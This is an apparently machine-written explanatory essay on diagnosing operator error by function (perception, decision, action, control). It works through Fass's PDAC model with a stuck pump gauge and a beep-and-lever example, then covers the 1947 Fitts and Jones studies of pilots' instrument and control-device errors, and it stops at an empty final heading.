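# Perception, decision, action and control: diagnosing operator error by function in automated systems

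## The operator's four functions and what a diagnosis by function claims

Diagnosis by function is a long-standing way to explain human error in automated systems. Investigators divide the operator's work into a few functions, such as perceiving and deciding, and ask which of them failed and why. An operator here is anyone who runs or supervises a machine that does part of the work itself, such as a pilot, a reactor operator, a ship's officer or the driver of a car that mostly drives itself.

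Suppose an operator in the control room of a chemical plant sees that the gauge for a cooling pump's bearing temperature reads 95 degrees. The written procedure calls for a shutdown above 90, so the operator shuts the pump down, and the plant loses its cooling water and a day's production. The pump was healthy, but the gauge was stuck. A first report might read "operator wrongly shut down a working pump", which treats the error as a bad decision, and the usual remedy for that is retraining. But the decision was correct for a bearing at 95 degrees. An investigator who recognizes this will trace the error to the gauge, and the remedy is to repair it and perhaps fit a second sensor beside it. Retraining would have achieved nothing and might have done harm, since an operator who has learned to hesitate over high readings may hesitate over a true one.

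### The terms

An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or takes over from a technical system. In an automated system, a machine does some of the sensing, analysing, deciding or acting that a person once did. Researchers often grade automation by these four stages. Automation rarely removes the operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how the "classic" approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so people tend to be making decisions when a sensor or display may also have gone wrong.

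The four functions are perception, decision, action and control. Fass (2014), in *Reclaiming human machine nature*, names exactly these in a model of the operator that goes by their initials, PDAC. In plain words, and with the pump as the example, they come to this:

| Function | What the operator does | How it could fail at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in information through sight, hearing or touch | The gauge shows 59 and the operator reads 95 |
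| Decision | Settles what is going on and what to do, from perception and knowledge | The operator reads 59 correctly but believes the limit is 50 |
| Action | Carries out the decision by movement or speech | The operator means to stop pump A and presses the button for pump B |
| Control | Steers attention, goals and checking | The operator gets absorbed in another alarm and stops watching the pump |

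The stuck gauge fits none of these rows because it is a fault in the input channel, which is everything that carries information to the operator, including sensors, displays, alarms and colleagues' spoken reports. In an input-channel fault, the information is wrong, missing or unreadable before it reaches the operator, whereas in a perception error the operator misses or misreads information that is correct and readable. Both leave the operator with the same false belief and can look alike to an observer.

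It can be hard to tell from a single case whether an error stems from the operator or the equipment. A train driver who passes a red signal seems to have made a plain perception error. But in British studies that Reason describes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large share of these incidents. Reason took this pattern across cases to suggest that the trouble lay less with error-prone drivers than with signals that were badly placed or hard to see.

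In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) tabulated 270 errors that pilots had made with instruments and signals. In 9 percent of them, the pilot had trusted an instrument that was dead or working improperly. Fitts counted these as pilot errors, which is understandable because a pilot can sometimes notice that an instrument has failed, but a different classification would have attributed the same errors to the instrument.

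### Where the chain from input to response comes from

The idea of a person as a chain that runs from input to response owes much to the Second World War. According to Fitts, psychologists had until then mostly accepted machines as engineers delivered them and studied how to help people adapt. Radar consoles, gunsights and crowded cockpits made that approach unworkable, and laboratories in Britain and the United States began to study the equipment itself. In 1944 the British Medical Research Council set up an applied psychology unit in Cambridge under Kenneth Craik. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit* describe Craik as having strong interests in both advanced engineering and the explanation of behaviour, a combination typical of the period.

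The idea of the feedback loop came from engineers. A thermostat, for example, acts on the difference between the set temperature and the room's temperature, and its action changes that difference. A one-way system gets no such return signal. Fitts compared it to a patient with tabes dorsalis, a disease of the nervous system, who can send signals to his arm muscles but can't tell what the arm is doing unless he watches it. A person steering a vehicle or following a target is part of a feedback loop, since he sees an error, moves, and sees what error remains. Correcting errors this way takes time. Fitts cites work that Woodworth published in 1899, in which people who had less than half a second for each movement were about as accurate with their eyes closed as with their eyes open, because they had no time to correct the movement by sight.

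In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) took the idea nearly to its limit. Because people respond more precisely and less variably when their task is simple, at least over short periods, Birmingham and Taylor wanted machines in which the human "need act only as a simple amplifier".

The second idea, a channel with limited capacity, came from telephone engineering. A single Morse buzzer, for example, cannot send a dot and a dash at the same time. In *Perception and Communication*, Broadbent (1958) argued that the nervous system acts to some extent as a single channel of this kind, and his experiments show how a psychologist can find where performance breaks down. Listeners heard two questions at once, in two voices, and had to answer only one. A visual signal told them which voice to answer, either before or after the questions, and they did better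 when it came before. The sounds reaching the ear were the same in both conditions, so the difference could not be due to one sound drowning out the other in the ear, and the limit had to lie further in. By the end of the book, Broadbent was describing the skilled worker as someone who selects cues, makes decisions about them and starts sequences of responses that feedback then controls, which is already close to the four functions.

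Engineers still use the scheme. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cover models of perception, cognition, decision-making and "actuation" (their word for motor output), and treat the human as a system with inputs, outputs, faults and hidden states such as workload and trust. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) likewise draws on models of perception, memory and decision-making to predict when operators will err. The lists differ a little. Wang and Pinto separate understanding a situation from choosing a response, while the four functions put both under decision.

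This double ancestry has left the word "control" with two meanings. In engineering, it means making a machine do what someone wants. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), a paper on autonomous ships, uses this meaning when it treats human error as an "unsafe control action", in which the operator's action does not match the state of the system, the procedures or the behaviour of the crew. By that standard, shutting down a healthy pump is an unsafe control action whatever the gauge showed. For Fass, control is a process inside the operator that guides thinking and behaviour by the operator's own goals and plans. It is close to attention and vigilance, and stress and fatigue affect it. Here, "control" has Fass's meaning, and levers, knobs and switches are called "control devices".

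### Slips and mistakes

An older and coarser division sorts errors by intention into slips, where the person intends the right action but executes it wrongly, and mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong, even if the person carries it out perfectly. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. One of the slips he describes is that of a driver who sets out for the fish store but follows the familiar road home because a stronger habit takes over at the turning.

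Reason reaches the same division by asking questions in order. Did the person intend to act? If so, did the actions go as planned? If they did, but the result was still not the desired one, the error is likely to be a mistake, because the plan was inadequate in some respect. By this test, pressing the button for pump B is a slip, and shutting down a pump at 59 degrees because of a misremembered limit is a mistake. The operator with the stuck gauge also did exactly what he meant to do and the plan failed, so his error is classed as a mistake too. Asking about intention does not separate bad reasoning from good reasoning about a false number. That separation is the main thing the four functions add.

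Some slips are failures of decision or perception, so the division between slips and mistakes does not match the division between failures of action and failures of decision. Norman excludes errors of goal-setting, decision-making and problem-solving from slips but includes "mode errors", in which a person misjudges the state the system is in. The four-function scheme treats that judgement as part of decision. In one experimental text editor, for example, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was waiting for commands would destroy the whole manuscript. Reason's slips and lapses include the case of a train driver who makes a perception error, seeing a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot.

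Norman also argues that something must monitor an action separately from whatever selects it and carries it out, because people often catch a slip as they are making it, sometimes too late to stop the movement. This is a fair reason for listing control as a separate function.

### Three claims to test

Any diagnosis by function, whichever list of functions it uses, rests on three claims:

1. An investigator can tell from the evidence which function failed.
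2. The first function to fail explains the later failures.
3. Knowing which function failed points to a remedy.

The pump makes all three look easy, mainly because whoever invents a story knows where the fault is.

Telling the functions apart is easiest in a laboratory. Broadbent reasons that if two different stimuli lead to the same response, and a treatment abolishes the effect of one but not the other, the treatment must act before the two causal paths join. Investigators can't rerun an accident with one thing changed, and the record may fit several explanations. Reason observes that an omitted step can begin in planning, in memory, in execution or in the checking that should have caught it, and the log shows only that the step is missing.

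A more basic objection is that the functions may not be separate. Bainbridge and Dorneich, in *Processes Underlying Human Performance*, regard the independent units of information, decision and action in classic human-factors work as too simple a basis for designing complex tasks. Their example is a radar operator looking at a faint trace. Some intensities occur both with an aircraft and without one, so the operator has to compare the trace with remembered ones and choose a level at which to call it an aircraft. That choice depends on the consequences of missing an aircraft and of raising a false alarm. An operator who misses an aircraft may have seen the trace perfectly well. An investigator would probably classify the miss as a perception error, although the error, if there was one, was in the decision.

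The first failure does not always explain the rest, though it can seem to, because a false number can lead to a false belief and then to a wrong act. The operator can still catch the error along the way. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) examines equipment that sends values and alarms to a reactor's operators. It acknowledges that misinformation "does not guarantee failure" by the operator, but assumes for the purposes of the case study that it does. This is a defensible simplification when looking for hazards in the hardware, but an accident investigation has to establish whether the misinformation explains the operator's failure, and so cannot assume it. Suppose the pump's gauge had stood at 95 all the previous night, while the pump was switched off and cold. An operator who looked back over the readings would have caught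 the fault. The gauge still failed first and control failed after it, but the gauge's failure does not fully account for the failure of control.

Some arithmetic in Fitts's report shows why this matters for sharing out the blame. If the errors of machine and operator are unrelated, their squares add:

σ²(total) = σ²(machine) + σ²(operator)

If the machine's and operator's errors are independent, a typical machine error of 10 and a typical operator error of 50 give a total of 51. A perfect machine would reduce that total by only 2 percent, so it makes more sense to work on the operator. If the errors rise and fall together, with correlation *r*, the squared total gains a further term, 2*r*σ(machine)σ(operator). At a correlation of one, the total is 60, and perfecting the machine brings it down to 50 or lower, since the machine may have caused some of the operator's error, as a stuck gauge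 does.

The claim about remedies has the best practical record. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman used the classification of slips to work out how designers could make them rarer, arguing that many features of existing systems invite them. Reason similarly advises that people will remain fallible but the conditions they work in can change. Fass offers a rule for the pump case: if a perception problem lies behind a poor decision, the analyst can question the "data input canal", his term for the input channel. With this rule, the analyst knows where to look next, but not whether the gauge was wrong or the operator misread it. A faulty gauge needs repair, while a misreading may need a clearer dial or a lighter workload. The third claim also offers no protection when the first one fails. An investigator who files the pump case under "decision" will still arrive at a remedy,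 but it will be retraining, which doesn't fix the stuck gauge.

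## Fass's 2014 proposal and the test of the beep and the red lever

Fass proposed PDAC in *Reclaiming human machine nature*, a paper in the proceedings of a conference on digital human modelling held in Crete in June 2014. The paper is mainly about the "augmented human", a person who lives or works through machines, such as a patient on a ventilator or an astronaut in a suit. Fass argues that engineers design for such people with too limited an idea of what a person is. The four functions take up a few pages in the middle, where Fass offers them as a tool for anyone who runs a simulation with a human operator and wants to explain why the operator departed from the task.

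### The functions, the loop and the setting

Fass describes each function by what it draws on, and adds a remark on whether it handles one thing at a time or several:

| Function | What it draws on | One thing at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sight, hearing and touch, including the sense of the body's own position | No, several senses work in parallel |
| Decision | Reasoning and emotion, applied to what the operator perceives and knows | Yes |
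| Action | Gesture and voice, usually through an interface or a communication channel | Yes, or "bimodal" |
| Control | The operator's goals and plans, attention, stress, fatigue, expertise, and trust in colleagues | Yes when conscious, no when unconscious |

"Bimodal" presumably means gesture and voice together, since Fass names those two modes of action. The remarks in the last column could matter to a diagnosis, although he does not apply them to one. If people make decisions one at a time, an operator who faces two alarms must delay responding to one of them, so a late response does not prove that the operator failed to notice the alarm.

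The four functions work together in a loop. Control steers the operator through what Fass calls perceptive and motor loops. For example, someone who pulls a lever can feel it move and adjust the pull.

Fass does not settle where emotion belongs in the scheme. He first lists it as a fifth function, making the name PDAC+E. A few paragraphs later he describes it as modulating the loop of the other four, and he also includes it in the definitions of decision and control. In the procedure, he asks only about the other four functions. If an operator hears an alarm, panics and freezes, one careful analyst might well classify the error under decision and another under control.

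Fass also wants every analysis to take into account the operational situation (his examples are traffic and weather) and the role of the operator, whom he assumes to be trained and authorised for it. For example, not answering a radio call may be an error for the person whose job is to answer it, but correct for the colleague in the next seat.

Fass's rule sends the analyst from a perception problem to the input channel, but Fass gives no matching rule for a failure of decision, action or control. The rule covers the stuck gauge only if the analyst interprets "perception problem" loosely, since the operator read the gauge correctly. An analyst who asked only whether the operator's perception had worked would answer yes, and might never check the gauge. Asking whether the operator had correct information does lead to the gauge, because that question covers both the operator's senses and the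 equipment.

### Comparing what should have happened with what did

The procedure uses five symbols. E is the world input, meaning what happens around the operator. S is the expected output and S′ the observed one. F is the prescribed function, the rule that should lead from the input to the output, and F′ is the function the operator actually carried out. In ordinary notation, S = F(E) and S′ = F′(E). The analyst then proceeds as follows:

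1. Record the world input E.
2. Work out from E and the prescribed task what the operator should do, which gives S.
3. Observe what the operator does, which gives S′.
4. Compare the two. If S = S′, conclude that F = F′, and the case is closed.
5. If S ≠ S′, conclude that F ≠ F′, and ask which human factor was involved, what triggered the failure and how the organisation contributed.

Nobody can observe F′. The analyst sees a signal, followed by a movement or no movement, and has to infer what happened in between. Fass writes that variations in "PDAC values" will help to identify the human factor involved, but he does not say what those values are or how to measure them.

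Fass also wants to extend the method to teams. Analysts would collect the PDAC measures for each person and correlate them over time with measures of the whole group, such as its safety, its efficiency and the number of spoken messages. The input channel matters more in a team because one operator's action is often another's input. If a colleague fails to call out the signal, the person at the lever may not be at fault.

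### The lever that never moves

Fass's illustration is about as simple as a task can be. The instruction is to move the red lever down on hearing a beep. He breaks the correct performance into steps and gives each a letter:

- The operator hears the beep (P).
- He remembers the instruction (D).
- He finds the red lever (P).
- The lever comes down (A).
- He feels that the mission is accomplished (C).

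In the trial, the beep sounds but the lever never comes down. S and S′ differ, so the analyst asks separately why there was no perception (P), no decision (D), no action (A) and no control (C).

There are five steps but only four questions, because perception occurs twice. "Why no P?" could refer to a missed beep or to a lever the operator could not find. A louder beep would help with the first problem and a brighter or better-placed lever with the second, so identifying a perception error is not enough to choose a remedy.

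Fass gives no probabilities, so the ones here are invented to show how much can be inferred from the unmoved lever alone. Suppose the operator has a 0.02 chance of missing the beep. If he hears it, he has a 0.01 chance of forgetting the instruction; if he remembers the instruction, a 0.03 chance of not finding the lever; and if he finds the lever, a 0.005 chance of not moving it. A step can be the first to fail only if every earlier step succeeded, so the probability of this is the step's own chance of failure multiplied by the earlier steps' chances of success. The US nuclear regulator multiplies chances of success in a similar way to combine its failure probabilities.

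| First failure | Function | Calculation | Chance | Share of silent levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the beep | Perception | 0.02 | 0.0200 | 31% |
| Forgets the instruction | Decision | 0.98 × 0.01 | 0.0098 | 15% |
| Does not find the lever | Perception | 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.03 | 0.0291 | 46% |
| Does not move the lever | Action | 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.005 | 0.0047 | 7% |

The chances add up to 0.0636, so the lever stays up in about 6 trials out of 100. Dividing each chance by that total gives its share, and the shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding. The most likely explanation is that the operator could not find the lever, but an analyst who always chose it would be wrong in more than half the cases.

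The ranking is also fragile. If the chance of not finding the lever were 0.015 instead of 0.03, missing the beep would become the leading explanation, with 41 percent against 30. *Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (2023), a study of how French nuclear inspectors read radiographs, reports basic values from CREAM, Hollnagel's 1998 method for estimating how often people err: 0.01 for a decision error, 0.003 for a missed action and 0.001 for observing the wrong object. The invented chances of forgetting the instruction and not moving the lever are thus of a plausible size. But CREAM's central idea is that the context of a task shapes the errors people make in it, so analysts should adjust the basic values for each control room.

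Now suppose a microphone in the room recorded the operator repeating the instruction after the beep. He must have heard the beep and remembered what to do, so only the last two steps could have failed. The chance of not finding the lever is 0.03, and the chance of finding it but not moving it is 0.97 × 0.005, or 0.00485. Not finding the lever now accounts for 86 percent of the cases and not moving it for 14 percent. The improvement in the diagnosis comes entirely from the recording.

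If this operator always repeats an instruction he has heard and remembered, silence on the recording would also narrow the error to two steps, with a 67 percent chance that he missed the beep and a 33 percent chance that he forgot the instruction. An analyst who always picks the most likely step would be right 46 percent of the time without the microphone and 77 percent with it. PDAC is of some help here, because breaking the task into steps shows where a microphone would be useful. An eye-tracking camera could also separate the last two steps by showing whether the operator had looked at the lever.

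The table also assumes that the beep sounded. In Fass's example the trace of the trial shows whether it did, but a log may record only that a computer sent the command to beep. If the loudspeaker fails in 2 trials out of 100, those failures account for 24 percent of the trials with no lever response, about as many as missed beeps do. None of the four questions directly covers loudspeaker failure.

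### When the outputs mislead

The rule that closes the case when S = S′ is unsound, because two different functions can give the same output for the same input, as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 do. An operator might miss the beep, see a colleague glance at the lever, and pull the lever just in time. Errors can also cancel out. At the pump, an operator who misread a healthy 59 degrees as 95, but also believed the limit to be 100, would correctly leave the pump running. Fass's procedure would pass both operators, and the weakness would stay hidden until the colleague was absent or the bearing really reached 95.

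More trials help if the inputs vary. If the experimenter sometimes leaves out the beep, an operator who pulls the lever from habit will reveal this by pulling it anyway. The test still won't detect the operator who watches his colleague, as long as the colleague hears every beep. To conclude that F = F′, the analyst would need matching outputs for every input that matters, including the unusual ones in which accidents tend to happen.

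The opposite rule, that different outputs mean different functions, is mathematically valid if both functions receive the same input. A stuck gauge breaks this condition, because the expected output depends on the bearing's true temperature, while the operator's action depends on the reading. S and S′ then differ even though the operator carried out F perfectly. The next step in the procedure is still to identify which human factor was involved, so the inquiry starts with the operator when the fault is in the gauge.

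An analyst can fix this by comparing the operator's action with the expected output twice, first using the true state of the world as the input and then using what the equipment presented. For the pump, the expected output is to keep running in the first comparison and to shut down in the second. The operator's action matches only the second, which suggests a fault in the input channel. If it matched neither, the analyst would have reason to examine the operator as well. The method requires a record of what the display showed, but many systems log only what the sensor sent or what the operator pressed.

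### What control means in the example

In the example, control is the feeling that the mission is accomplished, whereas Fass defines it as the steering of thought and attention. A feeling of completion comes after the lever has moved, so its absence cannot explain why the lever stayed up. At most, a premature feeling of completion could explain this, as when an operator believes that he has already pulled the lever. Control therefore has no row in the table of first failures.

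Control, as defined, can fail before anything else does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator's attention is elsewhere in 5 trials out of 100, and that he misses 30 percent of the beeps in those trials and 0.5 percent in the rest. His overall chance of missing the beep is still about 0.02, but roughly three-quarters of the misses come from the few inattentive trials. In the table, all the misses would count as perception failures. A louder beep might help, but so might removing the distraction, which someone going by the label "perception" would have no reason to look for.

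Control therefore fits poorly as one more step in a sequence, because it affects how well the other functions work and can make several of them fail together. A distracted operator is more likely to miss the beep and to forget the instruction, so an analyst can't treat the chances in the table as fixed from one trial to the next. Fass's example doesn't allow for this, although his definition does, since in it fatigue, stress and emotion act on control while control guides everything else.

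### Why Fass thinks functions are not enough

Fass treats the four questions as only part of a diagnosis. Directly after asking them, he writes that the answer "is not only analytical and functional", and that the analyst also has to understand how functions and malfunctions emerge from the way a person and a machine are coupled. He spends most of the rest of the paper arguing against describing people by their functions alone.

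Fass objects that cybernetics and cognitive science have taught engineers to see the operator as a device that receives data, processes it and responds. He grants that this view has been productive, but it leaves out the body. He thinks it has merely replaced the old division between mind and body with one between brain and body, in which the brain is a computer that could be made of anything. In *Augmented Human Engineering* (2012), he illustrates the point with a goldfish, which nobody would think of separating from its water and bowl.

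The proposal reflects a view about what a function is. In *Putting in Perspective Human-Machine System Theory and Modeling* (2013), Fass calls an earlier framework of his own "a mistake", partly because it treated function as a basic category. By then he thought that a function does not exist in its own right but depends on the shape of a system's parts and how they behave over time. Fass and Gechter (2015), in *Towards a Theory for Bio-Cyber Physical Systems Modelling*, likewise assume that function emerges from the organisation of the whole. *Human Machine Epistemology Survey* (2016), by Nazin and Fass, describes several traditions, including some that disagree with this view, such as behaviourism, which has no place for functions, and cognitivism, which ties each function to a module. Fass calls the four functions in the lever example a "convention", which suggests that he does not see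 them as separate parts of a person.

His earlier experiments show why the body matters to him. In *Integrative Physiological Design*, Fass (2007) had three trained volunteers draw ellipses in the air, 30 centimetres by 15, during flights that alternated between weightlessness and 1.8 times normal gravity. When they had no assistance, weightlessness mostly disturbed the position and tilt of the ellipses. A headset that showed a virtual scene improved both. The people and the instruction stayed the same while the gravity that their senses and muscles normally rely on changed. An analyst could correctly classify the tilted ellipses under "action", but that would explain very little. However, the flights involved only three people and tested a headset, so they are no evidence for or against PDAC.

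The same thought applies to the red lever. An operator might hear the beep, remember the instruction, see the lever and reach for it, but find that his shoulder strap stops his hand a few centimetres short. "Why no A?" is a good question to ask, and it leads quickly to the strap. The operator can act and the lever is sound, but a body of that size does not fit a seat of that design. On what seems the fairest reading, a function's name identifies where the trouble became visible, and the cause may be in the fit between person and equipment.

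Fass is less helpful on how to find that cause. He calls for a new theory based on biology and borrows much of it from the physiologist Gilbert Chauvet, who described living systems as sets of structures that act on one another at a distance. The 2014 paper doesn't turn this theory into steps an investigator could follow. Investigators can use the four questions in practice, with the objection to them as a warning.

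### No test and no known use

The 2014 paper reports no experiment with PDAC. The beep and the lever are an imagined trial, and Fass leaves simulating a realistic setting to future work. There are therefore no results on whether two analysts would answer the four questions the same way, or whether the answers lead to better remedies than an ordinary investigation.

PDAC also seems to have been neither developed nor used outside that paper. It does not appear in Fass's papers of 2007, 2012 and 2013, or in the one he wrote with Gechter a year later, where they reject methods based only on functional and behavioural analysis. His page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists his work up to 2020, and none of the titles mentions PDAC. In the abstract of *Human Systems Design* (2020), Fass, Bastien and Gechter call for a view of design that joins biology, physics and cybernetics, but they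 do not mention PDAC. If Fass developed the method further, he most likely did so in his 2016 thesis, *L'homme augmenté*. Nobody else appears to have used it in an accident investigation or experiment.

Similar lists are common, though. Wang and Pinto take theirs from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd described in his writing on combat. Evidence gathered with such lists can be relevant to PDAC's perception, decision and action, but it is less relevant to control because the OODA loop has no separate stage for it.

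## Wright Field, 1947: pilots' errors with instruments and control devices

Fitts's count of 270 instrument errors comes from one of two studies that he and Captain Richard Jones completed in 1947 at Wright Field, the US Army Air Forces' engineering centre in Ohio. One study dealt with what pilots read, saw and heard, and the other with what they did to levers, switches and knobs. Together they cover much of what Fass later called perception and action.

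Investigators at the time usually attributed an accident to pilot error, equipment failure, poor maintenance or poor supervision. Engineers then dealt with faulty equipment, while the people who selected and trained pilots dealt with pilot error. Fitts and Jones instead assumed that many accidents result from the way designers shape equipment and place it in the cockpit, as Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) reported in an article on the control-device study.

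### How they gathered and sorted the accounts

*Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947) describes how pilots' accounts of instrument errors were collected. The question on instruments began "Describe in detail some error which you have made" and covered errors in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. A pilot could also describe someone else's error if he had seen it happen. Fitts, Jones and three colleagues interviewed 50 pilots individually, with a wire recorder running, and another 50 in groups of five to ten. They also handed out printed forms to serving pilots and to former pilots at universities. They got 524 forms back, but only 187 described an instrument error.

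The matching question about control devices drew a much higher proportion of usable answers. Pilots might make fewer errors reading instruments than operating controls, but Fitts and Jones thought it equally possible that reading errors often go unnoticed or are harder to remember. For example, a pilot who raises the wheels on the runway notices immediately, but one who slightly misreads a fuel gauge may never find out.

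All the accounts were anonymous, which probably helped. *Human error on the flight deck* discusses a later British scheme that let commercial pilots report everyday errors in confidence, and describes freedom from questions of blame as a clear benefit. Fitts and Jones grouped the accounts by psychological similarity and subdivided most groups by the instrument or control device involved.

### What pilots misread

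| Category | Accounts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-revolution dials | 48 | 18% | Reads the altimeter 1,000 feet too high |
| Reversal | 47 | 17% | Takes a dive for a climb |
| Signals | 37 | 14% | Takes a colleague's reaching hand for the order to raise the wheels |
| Legibility | 37 | 14% | Cannot make out a dirty or badly lit dial |
| Substitution | 36 | 13% | Reads one instrument believing it is another |
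| Instrument not working | 25 | 9% | Trusts a dead tachometer |
| Scale | 15 | 6% | Takes the compass mark "30", which means 300 degrees, for 30 |
| Illusion | 14 | 5% | Feels the aircraft roll while the instruments show it level |
| Forgetting | 11 | 4% | Takes off without checking a gauge |

On a multi-revolution dial, the pointer goes round more than once, so the pilot needs a second pointer or a numbered window to know which turn it is on. The altimeter had three pointers, because a dial less than three inches across had to show about 40,000 feet in steps of 20. In 36 accounts, 13 percent of the total, the pilot misread it by exactly 1,000 feet. In most of them he believed he was higher than he was. One B-29 pilot, practising landings at night, flew his whole circuit 1,000 feet too low and hit the ground short of the runway. The bomber bounced in an open field and stayed in the air, and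 he landed it with a ruined nose wheel.

The altimeter in such a case is correct and readable, so misreading it is a perception error. But when 36 pilots make the same error by the same amount, the dial is a likely cause. Fitts and Jones also explained how pilots misread some of these instruments. On dials with a numbered window, the number turned slowly and continuously, so towards the end of each revolution the pilot saw more of the next number than of the current one and could read 90 miles an hour as 190.

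### What pilots did with the control devices

| Category | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: operating the wrong device | 229 | 50% |
| Adjustment: wrong position, speed or order | 83 | 18% |
| Forgetting to check, unlock or use a device | 83 | 18% |
| Reversal: moving a device the wrong way | 27 | 6% |
| Unintentional activation, as when a sleeve catches a switch | 24 | 5% |
| Being unable to reach a device safely, or at all | 14 | 3% |

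Pilots confused the engine levers in 89 of the substitution errors, and the flap and wheel controls in another 72. From left to right, the levers in the B-25 bomber were throttle, propeller and mixture, while those in the C-47 transport were propeller, throttle and mixture. One pilot familiar with the B-25 needed more power while landing a C-47, so he reached for the levers on the left and pushed the propeller control forward. The engines sounded as if they were responding. He was far enough from the runway to correct the mistake.

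More of the usual training might not have helped him, since his training was the reason he reached to the left. Fitts and Jones believed that pilots with thousands of hours might be even more prone to this error in a new aircraft than beginners, if they had spent most of those hours in one or two older models. They estimated that more than half of all control-device errors resulted directly or indirectly from differences between cockpits.

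### The same wrong movement from different failures

When a pilot reads an instrument in reverse, the error usually becomes visible as a wrong movement. One pilot, taking off in a B-24 from southern Florida before dawn, was relying on the artificial horizon, which shows an aircraft's tilt. It showed a dive, but he took it for a climb and pushed the nose further down. He realised his error only when the speed had reached about 195 miles an hour and he could hear air rushing over the cabin. Pushing the nose down was reasonable for an aircraft that was climbing too steeply, so the failure was in his reading of the instrument, although someone watching his hands would have seen an error of action.

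The control-device study also describes reversal errors. In one, the pilot of a B-25 bent down to adjust the rudder trim during a demonstration of flying on one engine. The trim control worked in the opposite direction to the correction he wanted, and he turned it the wrong way. Both he and the pilot in the earlier example moved a control in the wrong direction. Investigators can distinguish the two failures only from the pilots' accounts of what they had believed, and they rarely have such an account after a fatal crash.

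When an engine fails on a twin-engined aircraft, the pilot "feathers" its propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. Some pilots feathered the propeller of the good engine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Fitts and Jones could not always tell, even from the pilot's account, whether he had misidentified the dead engine, confused its button with the other engine's, or meant to press the right button and hit the wrong one. The first two are failures of perception or decision, and the third is a failure of action.

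They proposed a light inside each feathering button that would come on when its engine lost power, and a wider gap between the buttons. The light would help with the first two failures and the gap with the third. A designer who can make both changes does not need to know which function failed in a given accident. This is an advantage of redesign over a remedy aimed at the individual pilot.

Even trained pilots could read the artificial horizon backwards. Its moving bar stays parallel to the real horizon, which its designers apparently expected to feel natural. Walter Grether, a colleague at the laboratory, suggested that a pilot in cloud treats the cockpit as the fixed background and the bar as the thing that moves, which reverses the bar's meaning. Other instruments added to the confusion, because in a left bank the turn needle moved left while the bank pointer on the artificial horizon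 moved right. In experiments at the laboratory, M. J. Warrick found that people managed almost equally well under either of two opposite conventions, provided that everything followed the same one. Errors multiplied when associated instruments followed different conventions, a problem that inspecting each instrument separately would not have revealed.

### Trusting an instrument that had stopped working

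The 25 accounts of dead or faulty instruments are an early recorded class of input-channel fault. One P-47 pilot took off with a tachometer that showed 500 revolutions a minute at full power. He concluded that the engine was failing and pushed it to its emergency setting. It was actually turning at over 3,000, and he ran it like that for three or four minutes before landing. As with the stuck pump gauge, the operator responded sensibly to a false reading. The witness who reported the incident thought the pilot should have noticed the fault on the runway. That may be right, but a pilot whose engine really is failing on take-off has little time to check gauges.

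Fitts and Jones were fairly sympathetic to pilots who relied on failed instruments. Without a warning device, a pilot could discover that an instrument was dead only by comparing it with others, and when two disagreed he often could not be sure which was right. They recommended built-in flags to show that an instrument had failed. Most of the legibility errors belong with the errors from failed instruments, since the information was unreadable. The two categories together make up 62 of the 270 accounts, or 23 percent.

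Sometimes a pilot's lapse of attention caused the instrument fault. A C-47 pilot on a night supply drop was so intent on some lights below that he let the aircraft bank to about 50 degrees. The gyroscope in his artificial horizon tumbled, making the display meaningless, and he had started into a spiral before he understood what had happened. His control of attention failed first and caused the fault in the input channel, which then misled him. A full diagnosis must include both the distraction and the instrument's design, because most such instruments had no flag for a tumbled gyroscope.

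### The case for redesign

The accident that best supports Fitts and Jones's argument happened in Burma. A P-47 pilot on his first combat mission reported trouble with his fuel pressure about 15 miles from base. He tried everything else before his flight leader told him to change tanks, and the trouble continued after he turned the switch. The engine stopped, and he came down in a river and drowned. When his colleagues recovered the aircraft, they found the fuel switch halfway between the settings for the two tanks, where it supplied too little fuel. The official finding was 100 percent pilot error. The man who described the accident to the researchers disagreed, saying that the pilot had been frightened and believed he had turned the switch all the way.

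Fitts and Jones recommended automatic fuel selection or, failing that, a valve that could not be left between tank positions. Either seems clearly better than telling frightened pilots to turn switches more carefully. They also wanted distinctively shaped knobs, the same arrangement of levers in every aircraft and a design that prevented take-off if the pilot had forgotten an essential step.

They were more cautious about instruments. They concluded that good design should eliminate most reading errors, but only after a great deal of research, because few of the errors had an obvious remedy. For the altimeter, they could only list possibilities to test, such as a single pointer combined with a numerical counter.

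Some of the changes had begun before the studies appeared. In *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, Walsh describes how Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the same laboratory, investigated B-17 pilots who raised the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. The two control devices sat side by side and felt nearly the same. Chapanis fitted a small rubber-tyred wheel to one and a wedge to the other. This virtually ended the confusion, by Walsh's account, and the shapes became standard worldwide after the war. By late 1947, rules for new aircraft also required the flap handle to be at least 12 inches from the wheel handle. The Air Force and Navy agreed on a common grouping for the six basic instruments used to fly without outside vision.

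The older view survived alongside these changes. A newspaper reported the control-device findings under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*. Robert Garrett, a senior investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, called in the article for standard cockpits but also for more pilot training. Designers have since taken on much of the responsibility that Fitts and Jones wanted to give them. According to FlightGlobal, cockpit designers are expected to work out what mistakes pilots could make with new equipment and make those mistakes less likely and less serious.

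### What the numbers leave out

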